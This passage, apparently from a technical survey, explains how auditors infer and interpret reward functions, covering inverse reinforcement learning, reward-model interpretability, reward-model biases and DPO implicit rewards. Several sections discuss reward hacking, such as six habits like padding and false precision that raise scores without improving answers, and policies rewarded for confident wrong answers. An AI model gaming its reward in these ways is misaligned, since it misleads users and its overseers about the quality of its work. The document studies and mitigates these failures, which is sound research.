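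Skalse and colleagues also prove that data from one environment can't guarantee a usable reward in another. On a dry floor, turning left never leads to R, so an inferred reward of 1,000 for reaching R by turning left would fit the evidence perfectly. If the floor then got wet, that reward would add an average of 100 to the value of a left turn. The same problem affects every action whose results change, even if the auditor has perfect Q-values. This is a worst case, since a sensible method wouldn't normally infer a reward of 1,000 for something absent from its data. But its estimate for the wet floor would still come from its built-in assumptions, and the auditor couldn't check that estimate using evidence from the dry floor.

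### Watching the agent under different conditions

A second set of observations can separate immediate rewards from later ones. Suppose the developer trains another robot on the same reward with a discount factor of 0.5. Left is now worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and right 0.5 × 8 = 4, so with λ still at 1 the second robot goes left about 73% of the time. If the shaped table were the true reward, left would be worth 9 and right 4, and the robot would go left more than 99% of the time, so the developer can rule out the shaped table.

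Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transitions, are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant if the environments differ in the right way, which requires actions to have sufficiently varied effects. The junction doesn't meet this condition because the robot has no choice to make once it reaches a bay. Two discount factors would still show that unloading earns 2 more at L than at R and that the two turns earn the same. This is enough for an auditor to predict the robot's choice in either layout.

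A deadline can have a similar effect. If the robot's shift ends after one more move, it has no time to unload, so its choice depends only on the reward for that move. With the true reward it would go left half the time, but with the shaped reward it would nearly always go left to collect the 9. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a known deadline can also determine the reward up to a constant, if the states the agent can reach and the variety of its possible routes meet certain conditions.

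The conditions have to differ enough to produce a measurable difference in behavior. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, for example, the two robots would go left 85.8% and 85.6% of the time. An auditor would have to watch a huge number of trips to measure that difference precisely enough to use it.

A more serious problem for anyone auditing a finished model-free agent is that the theorems assume the agent has adapted to each environment and acts well for its reward there. If the auditor puts the trained robot in the building with swapped corridors without retraining it, the robot will keep turning left 86% of the time out of habit. An auditor who assumed the robot had adapted would conclude that unloading at R earns 2 more than at L, the reverse of the truth. To get useful evidence, the developer would have to retrain the robot in the new building.

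Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose environments for collecting demonstrations when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that, after the first phase, the loss from using the inferred reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. Using the reward in an environment outside the set may add a loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

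Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with 49 cells each. A version without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where the agent couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze like this, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach had the same reward.

They also ran tests on randomly generated environments with 20 states, and measured how much reward each method lost in the worst of 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. When the training environments varied unevenly, the loss was 0.13 for active selection, 0.20 for taking environments in turn and 0.24 for inferring the reward from a single environment. Copying the expert's actions from a single environment, without inferring a reward, gave a loss of 0.20, which was lower than the loss from inferring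 the reward there. When the training environments were about equally different from one another, active selection was only slightly better than taking turns.

These experiments used small environments where the researchers could compute the best policy exactly. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's degree of randomness is known. Villin and colleagues leave neural-network rewards to future work.

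### Agents that make mistakes

All these methods need some assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour, such as the exp(Q / λ) rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if an observer has to infer that relationship as well. They use "planner" for whatever turns a reward into a policy, including any biases and errors. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. If the robot always goes left, for example, all of these explanations fit:

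- It earns 10 at L and 8 at R, and it plans well.
- It earns −10 at L and −8 at R, and it plans to get as little reward as possible.
- It earns 1 for each action it happens to take, and it looks only one step ahead.
- It earns nothing anywhere, and it would go left whatever the reward was.

Watching the robot in more buildings wouldn't help, because each kind of explanation can fit whatever the robot does there. People usually resolve this sort of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The last two explanations are simple by this measure, because they require little more than a description of the policy. The second is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses two signs. A realistic account of a person would also have to describe that person's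 biases, so it would probably be longer than the empty explanations.

They conclude that an observer needs assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour, such as which actions count as mistakes. Part of their argument is informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is the shortest. But preferring simplicity gives no obvious reason to choose the first explanation over the second.

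Their paper is mainly about people, and an auditor of an artificial agent often has more information. If the developer trained the robot with Q-learning, the auditor knows that training pushed it towards higher reward, so the second explanation is very unlikely. Ordinary training failures are harder to exclude. If the robot had stopped exploring too early and settled on R, an auditor who assumed it had learned well would infer that R has the higher reward.

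Smaller errors in the assumptions also matter. If the auditor assumed a discount factor of 0.5 when the robot's was 0.9, the auditor would infer from the gap of 1.8 that L's reward is 3.6 higher than R's, instead of 2. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume a steady discount rate and indifference to risk, while people often discount unevenly and dislike risk. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong assumptions of this kind sometimes caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate assumptions reduced them.

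### When the auditor knows the reward but not the agent's beliefs

Even an auditor who knows the reward may be unable to predict what an agent will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study agents that act as if they choose the best action according to a world model. They assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the training environment, and that the observer can see how well each action turned out. They then work out which choices the agent might make after the environment changes.

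In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and tries to maximise the share of patients who recover. Doctors want to use it for patients taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. In the training data, 40% of patients already had that blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so this group adds 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage across all patients. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond once the drug changed their blood pressure. The AI might believe they would all recover on treatment 1 and none on treatment 0, or the reverse, so its estimate of treatment 1's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Since that range includes zero, the doctors can't tell which treatment it will choose.

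Observations from several environments narrow the range, sometimes enough to rule out an action. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how it changed, the range is always −1 to 1, so past behaviour can't rule out any action.

The uncertainty also grows if the AI has learned to pursue a stand-in for recovery, such as a particular test result. Suppose the auditor knows only that, among patients who recover, the test result is good at least 90% of the time, whatever their treatment and blood pressure. The AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage, measured by its own goal, could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. With no information about how the stand-in relates to recovery, the range is again −1 to 1. If the auditor could confirm that the AI was pursuing recovery itself, the range would return to −0.4 to 0.8, but the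 auditor would still have to find out what the AI believes about the other 60% of patients.

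## What does examining a learned reward function reveal?

If a developer trained a separate reward function and kept it, an auditor can examine it directly instead of inferring the reward from behaviour. The auditor can query it, trace how it computes a score, or search for the inputs it scores highest.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, gave two reasons for studying the reward as well as the policy. One is that a goal may be simpler than the means of reaching it. They borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict where the drive will end. Michaud and colleagues expect policies to become more complicated much faster than human objectives do, which would make the reward increasingly easier to read than the policy.

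The other reason is that a failed run doesn't show which part failed. Suppose the delivery robot trains on a learned reward and keeps going to the worse bay, R. The learned reward may be too high at R, or it may be correct and the robot may have stopped exploring too early. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) adds that training a policy just to test a reward often takes a lot of resources, especially if the auditor wants to know how the reward would work in many environments.

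These arguments depend on two assumptions: that people can understand a learned reward, and that understanding it helps them predict the policy.

### Early experiments with simple games

Michaud and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a known reward, using an expert's play and the correct reward for every step. This should be easier than learning from human judgements, but the networks still learned unexpected rules.

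In one experiment, an agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid and earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which could be in the top left or bottom right. The reward network received pictures from before and after each move. Michaud and colleagues made saliency maps, which show how much the predicted reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. Only the "after" picture had much influence. Calculating the true reward also requires the "before" picture, because the agent hides the block when it covers it. They therefore suspected that the network gave a reward of 1 whenever the "after" picture contained no goal block.

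They checked this with pictures that would never occur in the game. The network predicted a reward of about 1 for a grid with no goal block. When the grid had two blocks and the agent covered one, the network predicted about 0 instead of 1. With many blocks, it predicted a negative reward.

In a grid with two goals, the predictions changed to about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else. Policies trained on them still did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward, which an auditor who had found this rule might not expect. This is probably because covering a block still left fewer blocks in view and so earned more than any other move. Michaud and colleagues point out that the rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would then earn the most by going to that object.

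They also studied two Atari games by blurring parts of the screen and measuring how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the prediction depended mostly on the ball. In Seaquest, it depended mostly on the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward arrives. (Breakout updates its display one step too late to be useful.) When they removed the display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier. They then trained policies on these rewards and measured how many points the policies earned in the real game:

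| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score removed | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

The saliency maps were a poor guide to how well the learned rewards trained a policy. Without the score display, the Breakout reward, whose map looked sensible, produced a policy that scored 35% as many points as one trained on the true reward. The Seaquest reward, whose map looked noisy, produced a policy that scored 58% as many. Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat every change in the output as equally important. Doubling every reward changes all the outputs but leaves the best policy the same, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may completely change the policy even though the outputs change only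 slightly.

### Simplifying and comparing rewards

Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing the best policy, so an auditor can choose whichever shaped version is easiest to read. Jenner and Gleave's method searches for the potential that minimises the average size of the shaped reward, which pushes most rewards close to zero. Another version minimises how much the reward changes from one step to the next.

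The method worked well on hand-designed rewards. In one test, a 10-by-10 grid had a reward of 1 in one corner, disguised with several kinds of shaping, including random numbers. The method recovered something close to the original reward each time. Rewards learned from simulated comparisons or by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning still looked noisy afterwards. In the Mountain Car task, the method made learned rewards much simpler but left some noise. It left no noise in shaped versions of the true reward, so the remaining noise was probably real error in what the networks had learned.

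The simplest version may also differ from the reward the designer intended. The delivery robot's true rewards of 10 and 8 for unloading total 18. With potentials of 7.2 at the junction, 10 at L and 8 at R, the total falls to 1.8, because the robot earns 1.8 for moving from the junction to L and nothing for anything else. An auditor could see immediately that L is better than R, but not that the robot's job is to unload.

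A distance called EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how much two reward functions differ in ways that could affect the policy. It converts each reward to a standard form that cancels out potential shaping, and then calculates the correlation ρ between the two across a sample of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Two rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. A reward and its exact opposite have a distance of 1.

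To find out whether a learned reward is right, an auditor needs a correct one to compare it with. A game provides one, but developers who have to learn a reward usually don't have one. An auditor could still use EPIC to compare several learned rewards with each other, but rewards that agree might all contain the same mistake.

Another approach is to show people how the reward scores different behaviour. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) pairs a short stretch of an agent's behaviour with an alternative that starts from the same state, and gives the average reward for each. For instance, if a car driving straight earns 4 and the same car swerving earns 2, a user might guess that the reward penalises swerving. The method searches for alternatives that are similar to the original but earn a very different reward.

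Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network standing in for a person. The learned reward came from a simulated burning building where an agent rescues people. After training on 800 pairs, the network's predictions for new behaviour had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the reward, so they accounted for at most about a third of its variation. Wehner and colleagues think the examples may have missed some situations, and they note that the reward was noisy and often gave different values in situations that seemed similar.

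### Tracing a reward model's score

A language model's reward model is usually a language model itself, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. When it has read the whole answer, its internal state is a vector h, which has 4,096 entries in a typical model with eight billion parameters. The score is

r = w · h + b

where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results, so only the part of h that points along the direction of w affects the score.

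The vector h is also a sum. The network starts with a vector for the last token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of an MLP block, which processes the result. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the score is therefore the sum of w · (block output) over all the blocks, plus w · (starting vector) and the constant. A model with 32 layers has 64 blocks, and an auditor can calculate how many points each one contributes.

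*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for examining learned reward functions and applies it to two open reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of answers for each. The last MLP was almost always among the ten largest contributors. In Skywork-Reward, the gap in reward between the better and worse answers reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

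A large contribution doesn't prove that a block matters. To measure a block's effect, Nadaf replaced its activations for the better answer with those for the worse one, ran the rest of the network, and recorded the change in the score. If contributions predicted these effects perfectly, the rank correlation between the two would be 1. It averaged −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one pair of answers, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points, but replacing its activations had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP's activations changed the score by 30.31 points.

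This negative result is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because the replacement test used only three pairs for each model. Nadaf attributes the result to redundancy in the network, with other blocks making up for the loss of a late one. That can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because no block comes after it. Its tiny effect may be due more to how the test measured contributions or replaced activations. Still, an auditor would be wise to use contributions only to decide where to look, and to test a block by changing it before concluding that it matters.

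Nadaf also looked for directions in the internal state that correspond to concepts. Moving the state in the direction for "agreement" raised Skywork-Reward's score by about 1 per unit, and the directions for "confidence" and "hedging" raised it by 0.77 and 0.71. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so the directions probably share something more general, such as being a relevant answer.

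### Splitting the score into named parts

A block can do many things at once, so researchers also split the internal state into smaller features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild h from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ, the score is approximately

r ≈ Σ fᵢ × (w · dᵢ) + a constant

Here w · dᵢ is the number of points that each unit of the feature's activation adds to the score. For example, if w · dᵢ is −0.5 for an apology feature, an activation of 2 would take off 1 point. Nadaf proposes this analysis for existing reward models but has not yet run it.

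*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score comes from a few features. This doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can choose the best of four answers, on subjects from maths to safety. A four-billion-parameter model with the autoencoder averaged 73.8 out of 100, compared with 73.1 for an ordinary eight-billion-parameter reward model and 84.1 for the best model.

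People still have to decide what each feature means. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten features that best separated good from bad answers on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and links four of them to judging whether a statement is correct. One is labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks", which fits well. Another is labeled "Concluding or summarizing statements", which could just as easily describe an answer's style. Besides labeling safety-related features, *SAFER* (2025) tests whether they matter for safety by using them to choose how to corrupt or clean up a reward model's training data.

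A developer can also choose the parts of a reward in advance. ArmoRM scores each answer on 19 objectives, and a separate network weights them for each prompt. An auditor can therefore see whether an answer lost points for safety or for something else. The objectives seem to be partly separate inside the network. Nadaf found that the lists of top contributors for different qualities, such as safety and correctness, overlapped by 50–58% on average in ArmoRM, compared with 88% in Skywork-Reward. But each objective's score comes from a large network, and a score labelled "safety" could depend on something that only tends to accompany safe answers.

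### Explanations in words

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain in plain words why a reward model scored one answer above another. An explanation might be that the reward model favours step-by-step instructions. Another language model then rewrites both answers, changing that feature and as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, adding steps to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing them from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples in a further round of training with direct preference optimisation.

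Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. Explanations chosen from a fixed list of qualities passed 19% to 23% of the time.

The explanations were much better at predicting which answer the reward model would score higher, with 82% to 92% accuracy. Predicting a reward model's scores is easier than finding out what causes them. For example, someone could correctly predict that a detailed answer will score higher but wrongly credit the detail when the cause is the answer's confident tone. Some tests may also have failed because of the rewriting, since it is hard to add steps to an answer without making it longer.

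He and colleagues used explanations of 50 pairs to identify six habits that could raise a reward model's score without improving the answer. These included padding, repeating the user's details back, and adding a precise-looking margin of uncertainty. In one example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", which adds only formality.

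### Searching every one-word answer

All these methods start with answers that somebody chose. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, instead gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. That was about 128,000 answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

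Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based one scored "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, along with "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. The Llama-based one put "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went mostly to words for violence, along with slurs, while the Llama-based model's went mostly to fragments of computer code.

Both reward models also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, including "blacks" in one case and "homosexuals" in the other. Christian and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. If words for minorities appear mostly in offensive answers that judges reject, the reward model can learn to give the words themselves low scores.

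The search also showed that reward models distinguished more finely between pleasant words when the question asked for the greatest thing, and between unpleasant words when it asked for the worst. Some words, such as "sonder", scored well on both questions. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because common words are often positive. After allowing for this, the effect remained in five of the ten models for "greatest" and in eight for "worst".

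Searching every token can turn up problems that nobody thought to test for, but only in one-word answers. A policy will rarely produce the code fragments near the bottom of the list, so their order hardly matters. The top of the list matters more because training pushes the policy towards high scores.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models that the reward models started from. They used word lists from psychology to compare words about relationships with words about individual achievement. In answer to positive questions, Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher than Llama-based models did and achievement words lower, with effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten words included five about relationships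 and none about achievement, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models.

The probabilities Gemma and Llama assigned to these words already differed in the same way before the two were made into reward models. The difference persisted when researchers trained reward models from both on identical data. A reward model can therefore reflect values that didn't come from the people whose judgements it was trained on.

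### Biases, and whether removing them helps

Reward models tend to favour long answers, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that some recent ones have the opposite bias. They gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct answer that was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older model strongly preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, but did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded.

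All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such a reward would be rewarded for sounding certain when it was wrong.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases from finished reward models. To find a direction for hedging, they subtracted the average internal state for plain answers from the average for hedged ones, and scaled the result to length 1. If this direction is p, the corrected state is

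h − (p · h) × p

The final layer then can't respond to hedging through that direction. After the correction, the models scored plain answers higher on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. The method also reduced biases for length and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It didn't work well on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or on preferences for a particular language model's writing style. Fein and colleagues think these biases depend on several features that also carry information about quality, so removing one direction isn't enough.

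He and colleagues used the six habits they had found to make new training data. They added each habit to answers that people had rejected and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better answer. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same amount of general preference data. RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model falls for misleading answers, gave these scores:

| Reward model | Original | With general data | With data targeting the six habits |
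|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7 billion parameters) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

More than half of each improvement came from having more data of any kind. Knowing the biases added another 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points. On a second test, of biased judgements, it added 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points.

These scores measure the reward model, and a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested both the reward model and the policy. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward used in training while failing at what its designers wanted. The paper's reward model describes each answer with a set of non-negative factors and adds them up using shared weights. Training pushes most factors and weights towards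 zero, which should remove those that only reflect superficial features.

On test questions where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 for an ordinary reward model to 0.123. Accuracy on the full test, which also includes easier questions, rose only from 57.3% to 60.4%, so most of the model's mistakes must have had other causes.

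Duan and colleagues then used PPO to train two language models with this method. GPT-4.1 compared answers from one of the trained models with answers from the same model before training, and judged the trained version better 50% of the time and worse 22%. Two human experts, who compared 50 pairs of answers, preferred the trained version 51% of the time and the original 31%. These comparisons show that the training helped, but not that removing biases was the reason, because neither comparison included a model trained with an ordinary reward model.

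The paper also compares its method with five alternatives on eight standard tests. It reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the two starting models, but the individual scores it lists give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Much of the first model's gain comes from a single trivia test, where its score rose from 33% to 72%. For the second model, four of the five alternatives have higher averages than the new method. So although the method greatly reduced the preference for length, the evidence that this produced better policies is mixed.

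### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the highest score to the answer that people or a checker rated best. Early studies disagreed about how well accuracy predicts the performance of the trained policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak link in simulated experiments, where reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy was the best available predictor of how well people liked the trained models, though those models were trained by direct preference optimisation. *It Takes Two* (2024) compared ten reward models of increasing quality and found that, past a certain point, improving the reward model no longer improved the policy.

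Malik and colleagues tested two ways of using the same kind of reward model, and their results explain some of this disagreement. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models, each choosing from 16 answers per question, the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87.

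The pattern was different when 17 reward models were used to train policies with PPO. The starting language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and direct preference optimisation raised a model of the same kind to 60.3. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but all those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored about as well as the model trained with direct preference optimisation.

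That was true only when the reward model and the policy started from the same language model and trained on similar prompts. Otherwise, the policies were much worse, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

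One reason for the difference is that best-of-N sampling only chooses among answers that the language model already writes. PPO changes the language model, so the reward model has to score answers that are less and less like those in the benchmark. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores every better answer only 0.01 higher than the worse one is perfectly accurate, but gives PPO little to learn from. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Noam Razin and colleagues, which found that training also depends on how much the scores vary across a policy's answers to the same prompt.

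*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap". It reports that its benchmark, which tests whether reward models can judge answers for particular users, predicts the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO better than other benchmarks.

Checking a reward model's reasons may be more informative than counting its correct choices. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out a rationale before choosing an answer, and scored both the rationales and the choices. Accuracy alone was weakly related to how well the trained policies performed. The score that included the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy performance on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. If a reward model picks the correct maths answer because it is longer, the choice counts as accurate, but the model will also reward the policy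 for long answers that are wrong.

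## What is lost when a language model is trained without a separate reward model?

Training without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), saves developers a training stage but leaves auditors with no separate network to query or inspect. Anyone who has both the trained model and the model it started from can still calculate an implicit reward from the probabilities the two models give to an answer.

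### How DPO replaces the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback: earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The reference is normally the language model as it was before preference training. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The best policy for this goal has a known form:

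π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The policy shifts the reference model's probabilities towards answers with a high reward, and shifts them further when β is smaller.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But it disappears after one more step. Solving for the reward gives

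r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers' rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. This leaves a loss that contains only probabilities from the policy and the reference model, so developers can train the policy directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose a chatbot has only two answers to a customer, a polite one with a reward of 1 and a rude one with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. The best policy gives the polite answer a probability of 0.73 and the rude one 0.27. An auditor who knows only these probabilities can calculate implicit rewards of ln(0.73 / 0.5) = 0.38 for the polite answer and ln(0.27 / 0.5) = −0.62 for the rude one. The gap of 1 is correct, but both rewards are 0.62 too low because they leave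 out ln Z(x).

In principle, nothing else is lost. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log ratio can represent any reward a Bradley-Terry model could learn, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. In their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary over a human-written one about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time.

### A reward that always agrees with the policy

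*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) includes a proof that a policy is always the best policy for its own implicit reward, given the same drift penalty. This holds for any language model, however it was trained, as long as the reference model could also have produced its answers. The implicit reward is therefore a poor tool for finding training failures. Suppose the preference data favoured politeness, but training went wrong and the policy gave the rude answer a probability of 0.73. The implicit reward would then be higher for the rude answer. A separate reward model might still score the polite answer higher, and an auditor would then see that the policy had not learned to favour the answers the reward model scores highly.

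The implicit reward measures how much training changed an answer's probability, not how likely the answer is. If the probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the implicit reward is −0.69, even though the policy might still give that answer more often than any other. An auditor therefore needs the reference model, which a developer may not release. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a fallback that treats the reference probability as 1, so that only the policy's probability counts. This could reverse the ranking of two answers, because one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 would score higher than one whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.05.

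The correct reward formula also depends on the training method. SimPO, a method related to DPO and described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has no reference model and uses the average log probability of the answer's tokens as its reward.

Breaking the implicit reward into parts is harder than breaking up a reward model's score, which comes from one list of weights applied to one internal state. The implicit reward adds up differences between two networks' log probabilities over every token in the answer. Splitting it by token seems natural, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that each token's share is

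β × ln(π / π_ref) = r + V(next state) − V(current state)

V is the value of the text so far, roughly the reward still to come. Each token's score is its reward plus the change in V, which is potential shaping without a discount. Suppose a maths answer earns a reward of 1 at the end if it is correct and nothing before that. If a mistake halfway through lowers V from 0.8 to 0.3, the token containing the mistake scores −0.5, although its reward is 0.

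Such scores can still help locate where an answer went wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes methods that learn from whether whole answers are correct and then use the log ratios to score individual steps. But the scores don't show an auditor which features of an answer are rewarded. They also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the fifth of tokens with the largest implicit rewards during training overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end.

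Testing whole answers works better. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a DPO-trained model write several answers to each prompt and ranked them by implicit reward. The top answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the bottom ones, which clearly indicated a bias towards length. Subtracting 0.023 points per character from the reward changed the average difference to −21 characters. Further DPO training on the corrected rankings, mixed with some of the original preference data, raised two models' win rates by 8.0 and 9.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers that adjusts for length. So the implicit reward contained useful information about quality, and an auditor could have found its main bias by querying it.

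### Implicit and explicit rewards on new answers

An implicit reward and an explicit reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same preference comparisons. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from three language models and tested how often each scored the preferred answer higher. On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons between the two models, nearly a tie. On other datasets it was more accurate in over 90%, but the margin was small, with the implicit model's accuracy dropping by 3% on average and 7% at most.

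One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, which is harder. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it produced no correct routes itself. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the relative change in an answer's probability. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to three in a billion, the answer gets a higher implicit reward, but the model will still almost never write it.

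Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to surface wording. An explicit model scores its internal state after processing an answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to produce similar states. Raising the score of "Yes, I agree" therefore usually also raises the score of "That's right". An implicit model learns by making particular tokens more probable, which can make other ways of saying the same thing less probable. They prove that, in a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed internal states, an implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% on tokens that were absent from training, while an explicit model can do better.

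In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds of model were perfectly accurate on the original wordings. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, but the implicit models fell to about 2%. This is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

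They also trained both kinds from six language models with one to eight billion parameters, on either chat or maths data:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same test with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
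| Maths | A different maths test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

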